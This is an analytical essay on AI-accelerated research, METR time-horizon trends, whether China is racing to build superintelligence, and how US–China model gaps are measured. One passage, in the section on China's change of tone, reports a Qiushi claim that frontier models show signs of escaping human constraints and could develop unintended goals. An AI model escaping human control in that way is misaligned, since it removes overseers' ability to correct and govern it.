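Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To double yearly progress from two units to four while compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

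Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers' labour and compute for trials. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute).

With the same compute, researchers must do four times as much work to double the pace of research and nine times as much to triple it. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold speed-up its staff informally report.

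The calculation depends heavily on its formula, in which labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Even so, speeding up the search for algorithms tenfold with the same chips would take a hundred times the labour. A company can copy AI researchers far more easily than it can hire people, but the copies also need chips. If some trials cannot be shortened, extra labour will help even less than the formula implies. Compute therefore matters to the race even if AI takes over most of the thinking.

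#### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further if it continues.

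Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That assessment is compatible with the decision because it covered only one model, while the decision was about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects them to make progress, or when. It also kept its forecasts out of METR's published assessment.

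A company that is selling shares has an obvious reason to make its progress sound fast. But there is some evidence against this explanation, because Anthropic had been playing down its acceleration in public. Its public report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic may plausibly have crossed its threshold by July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

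METR's assessment shows that at least one American laboratory is using AI as believers in an intelligence explosion would expect, with measurable results. The assessment covers only that company, so it cannot show that every American laboratory is accelerating.

### Has progress levelled off?

The idea that AI had plateaued was most persuasive in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it underwhelming. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the prospect of very fast progress seriously, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that much larger training runs had not produced any very large jumps. He still thought progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate.

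One way to check is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025.

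The table compares this with the doubling times Greenblatt gave in 2025 and shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

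Doubling times have become shorter, whereas a plateau would make them longer. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the last two rows.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with allowance for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. A model with a measured horizon of 27 hours might therefore have a true horizon of 12 or 62 hours, while the trend would look much the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could distort the trend as well.

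Forecasters have also tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The November figure was only a little above her original guess, though on different tasks. The acceleration at Anthropic was a bigger surprise. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

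A narrower version of the plateau view has held up better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these fields, a program can check the answers, so developers can easily reward a model for getting them right. Training a model this way to choose a promising line of research is harder, because the results may take years to appear.

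METR included some tasks of that kind. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their judgement may be getting better. If it improves slowly, people will have to keep choosing the direction of research, which may limit how fast the research moves.

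Models could continue this trend through 2028 without becoming superintelligent. If horizons kept growing tenfold a year, models would handle tasks of about 270 hours, or seven working weeks, in November 2027, and tasks longer than a working year in 2028. A model that could complete half of the software tasks that take a person a year would be very valuable, but it might still be worse than an ordinary manager at deciding which work was worth doing.

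### Does superintelligence make sense as a goal?

Some critics think companies cannot build superintelligence because the idea is confused. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI a myth. He argues that no machine has unlimited intelligence, that people wrongly credit machines with motives of their own, and that skill at calculation does not give them power over the physical world.

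These are reasonable objections to the idea of an all-powerful machine, but they have less force against ASI defined as AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A machine can meet that definition without unlimited intelligence or any motives, as long as people can compare it with humans task by task. The definition is somewhat vague, since nobody can say exactly how many tasks count as "nearly all", and no machine can far exceed humans at noughts and crosses. But people often build things that have vague definitions.

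In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that intelligence lies on a single scale along which machines will overtake people. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their routines around a new technology and adopt it slowly in risky fields. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

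The argument about slow adoption applies less well to AI research. An AI company can use a new model internally before releasing it, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Slow adoption could therefore delay AI's effects on hospitals and factories without delaying the next model much. The argument works better against the claim that ASI would quickly bring its owner wealth or military power, because those depend on the outside world.

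Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks something similar could happen, but he lists reasons it might not, including errors in the estimates and bottlenecks nobody has hit yet. The evidence doesn't justify predicting a date, because METR measured one doubling of pace, on tasks with clear answers, and superintelligence would require several more doublings as well as better judgement. But the evidence does make confident claims that ASI is many decades away much harder to defend than they were in 2025.

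The companies could also decide to slow down. Amodei called on the industry to do so in September 2026, and on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them for its own research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that slowing development itself would require the whole industry to act together.

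### Companies or the country?

The best-known proposal to bring the government into this work came in November 2024, when the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission described AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which most people would call superintelligence.

The commission's plan was milder than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. It wanted long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement. Companies would still have built the models, whereas the original Manhattan Project built its own factories and laboratories, and the government owned the bombs.

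Some people who take superintelligence seriously opposed the idea. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that China would respond to an American bid for an AI monopoly, perhaps by sabotaging the project, whose data centres would be impossible to hide, or by starting its own.

Congress did not create the programme. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, but it sets no goal of building AGI or ASI. It calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and power supplies, and more exports of American AI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to apply AI to scientific research using the Energy Department's data and supercomputers. It could contribute to better AI, but it is not a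 project to build superintelligence.

Senior officials have not talked as if they were running an ASI project either. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to "godlike superintelligence" had been wrong, because the leading models were converging on similar capabilities. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Both made these comments before the results of 2026, and the administration's language has since become grander. But Trump's "Super Intelligence" order renamed AI without adopting a plan to build ASI, and Bessent and Burgum talk about staying ahead of China without saying at what. The administration also approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which would be an odd choice if it believed the two countries were close to the end of a race to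 ASI.

The federal government spends far less on AI than private companies do. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic alone has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. The government also helps through permits and trade policy, but it doesn't own the models or choose what the laboratories work on.

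It is therefore more accurate to say that several American companies are trying to build ASI than that the United States is. This matters for domestic policy because a president who wanted to stop or slow the work would have to restrain private companies rather than cancel a federal project. The distinction may matter less to the Chinese government. American law already lets the president order companies to put national defence contracts first, and Chinese planners could reasonably assume that the US government would take control of a superintelligence if an American company built one.

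## Is China trying to build superintelligence?

The Chinese government does not appear to be trying to build ASI. Its main AI plans focus on using AI throughout the economy and contain little about AGI. The founders of several leading Chinese AI companies say their companies want to build AGI, and the head of Alibaba has said he wants ASI. People disagree about how far to trust these plans and statements, because the government could be hiding a programme, the companies could be exaggerating their ambitions, and either could change course.

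### What the state's plans pay for

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. It aimed to make China the world's "primary" leader in AI by 2030, with a domestic industry worth $150 billion, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The planners also wanted China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. In October 2018 Xi ordered the country to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, as Abiri notes.

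This is the language of rivalry, but it predates ChatGPT by several years, and leading the world in AI meant something different then. In April 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, staged a debate between a sceptic and someone who believes China is racing to build AGI. The sceptic points out that Beijing's priorities in those earlier years were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. A heavily promoted AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

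The AI Plus initiative, which appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and public services. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and deal with China's demographic problems.

The current five-year plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, committing China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is a cautious phrase, with no method, budget or date. The plan is much firmer about *embodied AI*, meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world. Embodied AI is also a main target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. For semiconductors, the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls.

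Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, testified to a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology that speeds up many industries and services. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, so the economic focus does not make China's use of AI harmless.

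Chan does call China's effort to make advanced chips without foreign help "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers, the state pays for much of the work, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine. This gives some idea of what Chinese leaders do when they badly want a technology, and nobody has found a similar programme for AGI. An ASI project would need these chips, but China has enough economic and military reasons to want them anyway, so the chip programme could exist with or without a plan to build ASI.

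#### One term with two meanings

The believer's best official evidence is from spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence". China's top leaders had not used the term before. But the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. A couple of months later, a commentary in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, interpreted the phrase in this milder sense. ChinaTalk's sceptic treats such commentaries as the usual way to clarify leadership statements.

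The ministries' spending also fits the milder sense. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces. Its projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the 100,000-chip clusters American companies were building. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own AGI initiatives, but the details were largely about healthcare, city management and government services.

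In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced a larger sum: 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years to support AI. Its chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security and named computing centres as a priority, which those who believe China is racing take as a serious commitment. But the money also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and state banks tend to avoid speculative research. A programme that spreads $28 billion a year across all these fields is hard to see as a bid for AGI.

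### A change of tone in 2026

Official language has changed more since mid-2026 than official spending has. In July, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai himself. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interprets this as a move to make AI a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. The speech itself was less dramatic. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency, presents AI as a new engine of growth that should remain a "trusted tool" of humanity. It quotes Xi as saying AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo.

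By then, the state press was already discussing superintelligence itself. In January, People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue between one of the paper's commentators and a scientist who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Their term, *chaoji rengong zhineng*, does not have the double meaning of the Politburo's phrase. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said in September that it "attaches importance" to Trump's "super intelligence". This is much weaker evidence, because it was a polite reply about Trump's new name for AI.

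The most striking text appeared in mid-November in Qiushi, the Party's journal of theory. A shorter version on its website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not intend, and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

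Qiushi's warning is evidence that some people near the top of the Party take an intelligence explosion seriously. ChinaTalk's believer had already argued that people who worry about AI destroying humanity must think very powerful AI is possible. But a government that thinks so isn't necessarily trying to build it, and might try to stop everyone from racing instead of racing itself. Qiushi's articles lean towards control. A companion article, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), says AI should stay under human control at all times and urges governments to stop treating it as a weapon against each other.

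The article may not signal a change in policy. The journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion. The article also appeared only days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, after which Trump announced that the two would "do some joint guardrails" for AI. A warning about dangers no country can handle alone was useful preparation for that meeting, whether or not Xi believes it.

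### What the companies want

Chinese founders are much more direct than Chinese officials. "Our destination is AGI," says Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has described research on AGI, superintelligence and "superalignment", the problem of making a superintelligent system follow human intentions. He wants his company to lead the world.

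Alibaba changed its stated goal from AGI to ASI in 2025. In February, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was AGI, which he defined as AI able to do more than 80% of what humans can do. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up about half of the world's economic output. In September, at Alibaba's annual cloud computing conference, he called AGI a certainty and only a starting point. He said the ultimate goal was now ASI, a system that could improve itself and surpass humans in every area.

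Wu's speech is the clearest statement of a superintelligence goal by the head of a large Chinese company, and it closely resembles what Altman said the same year. Commercial incentives weaken both as evidence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has an interest in persuading customers and investors that demand for it will be enormous.

By late 2026 some laboratories were also talking about having models train better models, a method that might lead from AGI to ASI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in ASI. A company that expects only a very capable product has little reason to think about world domination, but this method could lead to ASI whatever the company expects.

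These companies do not represent the whole industry. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, has said that today's best AI is "far from AGI" and that nobody knows how to get there. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI has retreated from building its own foundation models. American developers mostly expect to reach AGI by scaling up language models, but prominent Chinese scientists disagree. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think real AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

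If Zhu and Yao are right, some of China's spending on robots is AGI research by another route, not an alternative to AGI. The plans give no sign that officials see it this way. The plans promote robots for use in factories and homes, and China has obvious advantages in making them. But an American who looks only for labs like OpenAI could easily miss Chinese work on AGI.

How much money a company raises and spends is better evidence of its aims than its founder's speeches, and by this measure the Chinese companies look less committed than the American ones. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone, by Chan's figures. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including its public share sale, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. But smaller budgets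 don't prove that the Chinese companies are less ambitious. Liang has complained that Chinese investors want quick profits and hesitate to support real innovation, so he may be spending less than he would like.

### What conduct reveals

Some early arguments that China was not racing have proved wrong. In 2023 sceptics argued that the Party could never tolerate powerful language models, since no developer can guarantee that a model will stay silent about the Tiananmen Square massacre. They predicted that Chinese models would remain weak or that the government would shut them down. The government licensed them instead, although Baidu, which showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, had to wait months for permission to offer it to the general public. Chinese laboratories have since released models that people use worldwide.

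The delay is weak evidence against a race, because a government in a hurry would not have held back its leading chatbot for months. But the failed prediction also shows that it is risky to infer what the Party will do from what it ought to want. Meanwhile, Chinese developers kept training larger and larger models.

*从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), an essay on AI and world order, gives the sizes of three recent Chinese models. The table compares them with earlier models from the same companies. Each model uses only some of its parameters, called its *active* parameters, for any one word.

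| Developer | Earlier model | Total parameters (active) | 2026 model | Total parameters (active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | GLM-5.3 | 743 billion (40 billion) |

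All three companies have at least doubled the total size of their models. But training compute depends mainly on the number of active parameters and the amount of training data, and active parameters have grown by only about a third in DeepSeek's models and a quarter in Zhipu's. This fits Chan's description of companies trying to get more out of limited chips. Moonshot's active parameters have more than tripled, which fits the believer's case better.

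Larger models are therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese laboratories want to stay near the frontier, but weak evidence that they are trying to build ASI, since a company that only wanted to sell a good coding assistant would also train larger models. They are even weaker evidence of the state's aims, because the state did not train them.

#### Would China build huge clusters if it had the chips?

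ChinaTalk's believer argues that China has no 100,000-chip clusters because American export controls have kept the chips out. Public statements by Chinese company leaders give this some support. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions.

The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, by one estimate, enough for several such clusters. But the chips went to many smaller data centres, many of which were partly idle. On this view, China lacked people who believed in AGI strongly enough to bring the chips together.

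The sceptic has the stronger argument about the government. A shortage explains why China has fewer chips in total, but not why officials let them be spread out, since a country that had few chips and badly wanted ASI would have more reason to pool them. The argument is weaker against the companies, because Moonshot cannot order a provincial government to hand over its data centre, however strongly Yang believes in AGI.

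More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Chan reports for Brookings that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected the race to end within a few years would probably have bought as many as it could, but accepting a slower start in exchange for independence from foreign chips might be sensible if it expected the contest to last decades.

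### Evidence that could settle it

Official speeches, larger models and spending on chips could all be expected whether or not China is trying to build superintelligence. Other kinds of evidence would better distinguish between the two possibilities.

| Sign | What a state race to ASI would probably involve | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Central funding | Very large sums for a few frontier laboratories | Money spread across chips, robots, drones and many other uses |
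| Pooled compute | Officials moving scarce chips into a few enormous clusters | No concerted move by the government to centralise compute |
| Secrecy | Laboratories keeping their best models and methods private | Open release of very large models, with some limits on travel |

Central funding and pooled compute are the most useful signs because they are too expensive for a government to do just for show. ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that a radical centralisation of resources, along with a change of tone in public statements, could signal a change of course. By late 2026 the tone had changed somewhat, but nobody had reported any such centralisation.

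The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Rendall and colleagues do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3, and *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a state media report, celebrated it as the world's largest open model. A government that expected a frontier model to bring it world dominance would be unlikely to let rivals download one. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. That may reflect an ordinary fear of spies or arrests, though such a fear would not explain a sudden end to open releases as easily.

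China could also be hiding a programme, as the Soviet Union hid its Moon programme. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of a secret national ASI project at 50%. If such a project would escape notice 30% of the time, seeing no sign of one should lower that estimate to about 23%. If it would escape notice 80% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how easy an ASI project would be to hide. A new data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much electricity as a city, and satellites would see it. A project that quietly used Alibaba's and Huawei's existing data centres would be much harder to spot.

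Some people who distrust Chinese denials compare them to Russia's assurances that it had no plans to invade Ukraine. The comparison equally supports people who doubt that China is trying to build superintelligence. Western governments disbelieved Moscow in early 2022 because they could see well over 100,000 troops near the border, and nobody has yet pointed to similar evidence of a Chinese effort to build superintelligence.

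China's plans can also change. The investor Allen Zhu dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" in 2024, but by February 2025 he was saying that DeepSeek had almost made him a believer. If Xi changed his mind in the same way, he would have several strong laboratories and a growing chip industry to work with, and the current evidence that China is not racing would quickly go out of date.

### Who says China is racing?

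Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and that American companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify racing each other.

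"When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, examines technology companies as power brokers. The account in Transformer, written by one of the four and drawing on the paper, traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan. OpenAI was using those fears that same year, when Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

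Other companies also used the race to advance their own interests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan and brought it into every request, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

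AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race story as a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. A speaker at the Brookings discussion said that talk of a race is often a rationalisation Washington adds to a policy afterwards, because American politics works well when there is a competitor. The speaker added that some people on both sides really do see a race.

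Transformer's evidence convincingly shows that companies mentioned China when they wanted something, but it is weaker on whether they caused officials to believe in a race. Some of the people who designed the Biden administration's chip controls came from research institutes, and at least one had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. They had non-commercial reasons to fear advanced AI. The companies also wanted incompatible things, so a single commercial interest cannot explain the story of a race. Anthropic uses competition with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

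The critics have connections of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which it lists among the institutes that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote "The Most Dangerous Fiction", "When the Chips Are Down" and the Wire China essay. Transformer's editor also co-wrote the 2026 paper, and Rendall and colleagues rely on this work. These publications are therefore closer to one line of argument than to several independent findings. Chan's testimony and ChinaTalk's debate are better corroboration because they rest on Chinese plans and budgets rather than on anyone's motives in Washington.

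### Interested speakers can be right

A company that profits from a belief may still be right. Rendall and colleagues accept that some promoters of the race probably believe in it, but they also see similarities to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The US Air Force did this during the missile gap, but its interest in a bigger budget did not prove its estimates wrong, which only a count of Soviet missiles could do.

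The companies' claims about China have a mixed record, so their source alone is not a good reason to dismiss them. Altman's claim of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" does not match anything known about Chinese policy in 2017, when the state was dividing modest sums among small projects. The more general warning that Chinese companies could become serious competitors has held up much better, as DeepSeek's success showed.

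People on the Chinese side also have interests that distort what they say. Beijing benefits if foreigners think it wants only cooperation and better factories. ChinaTalk's believer dismisses as diplomatic rhetoric Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's assurance that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition." Chinese founders also have investors to impress. It would be inconsistent to discount Altman's account of China because he wants money while taking Liang's account of DeepSeek, or Ding's account of the government, at face value.

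American talk of a race can also change what Chinese officials want. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

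## How the distance between models is measured

Two measurements of the distance between American and Chinese AI appeared on the same day, a week after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate by the research group Bloomberg Intelligence for June, just before Kimi K3 came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, rated Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best American models at cyberattacks. Around the same time, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 calculated gaps for Kimi K3 ranging from six weeks to eleven months in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

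All of these figures could be right, because they differ in the tests they use, the models they include, and whether they look back or forward in time.

### Looking back and looking forward

The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has today. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the capability the leader has today. People who say that China is five months behind usually mean the backward-looking gap, because anyone can work it out from past scores. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and how much AI will speed up research.

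The two gaps are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same speed. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on some index, the follower gains 10, and they are 7 points apart. The leader had the follower's score six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. But the follower will need more than eight months to gain 7 points, and by then the leader will have gained about 10 more. If the leader speeds up, as METR thinks Anthropic has, a six-month gap represents a larger difference in capability than before.

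Both gaps also depend on whether unreleased models count. Most comparisons use release dates, because outsiders can rarely test unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the general public did not get a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, until June. A Chinese company that releases its models sooner after training will look closer to the frontier than it is. scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in American laboratories could add about a month to the true gap. The effect may have grown since November, when Anthropic paused general releases of its most advanced new models, because a Chinese company can now catch up with Anthropic's public models while falling further behind its private ones.

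### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Raw test scores are a poor guide to how far apart models are. Moonshot AI lists scores between 91.0% and 94.1% for six leading models from both countries on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The test is too easy to separate them, and a far too hard test wouldn't separate them either, because they would all score close to zero. Developers also don't all report results on the same tests.

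*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with both problems by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here, the students are AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, uses a simple version in which a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability *a* and the task's difficulty *d*. On CAISI's scale,

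chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)).

The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then 10^((*a* − *d*)/400). They are even when ability *a* equals difficulty *d*, and every 400-point increase in ability relative to difficulty multiplies them by ten.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that model's ability at 800 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task of difficulty 1,000, GPT-5.5 is 260 points above the task, which gives it odds of about 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance of success. DeepSeek is 200 points below it, which gives odds of about 0.32 to 1, or 24%. GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times as good, and that ratio would be the same on any other task because the difference in ability is always 460 points, although the difference in percentages varies a great deal.

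| Difficulty of the task | GPT-5.5 succeeds | DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 99% | 91% | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 82% | 24% | 58 points |
| 1,600 | 12% | 1% | 11 points |

A computer estimates every ability and difficulty by starting with guesses and adjusting them until the formula's predictions fit the real results as closely as possible. This allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test. Suppose a Chinese model solves half the tasks in test X, an American model solves half the tasks in test Y, and difficulty doesn't vary within either test. If a third model solves ten out of eleven tasks in X but half of those in Y, then Y is 400 points harder than X, and the American model is 400 points more able than the Chinese one.

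Epoch AI's capability index works similarly but uses a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its result on each task. It also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, when the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

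The main weakness of both methods is that they reduce a model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one for interpreting images. A model that is excellent in one field can therefore get a low overall score. Another problem is that few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, and the difficulty of these benchmarks is very uncertain. Yet these benchmarks matter most for comparing the best models.

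### Arena and the 2.7% gap

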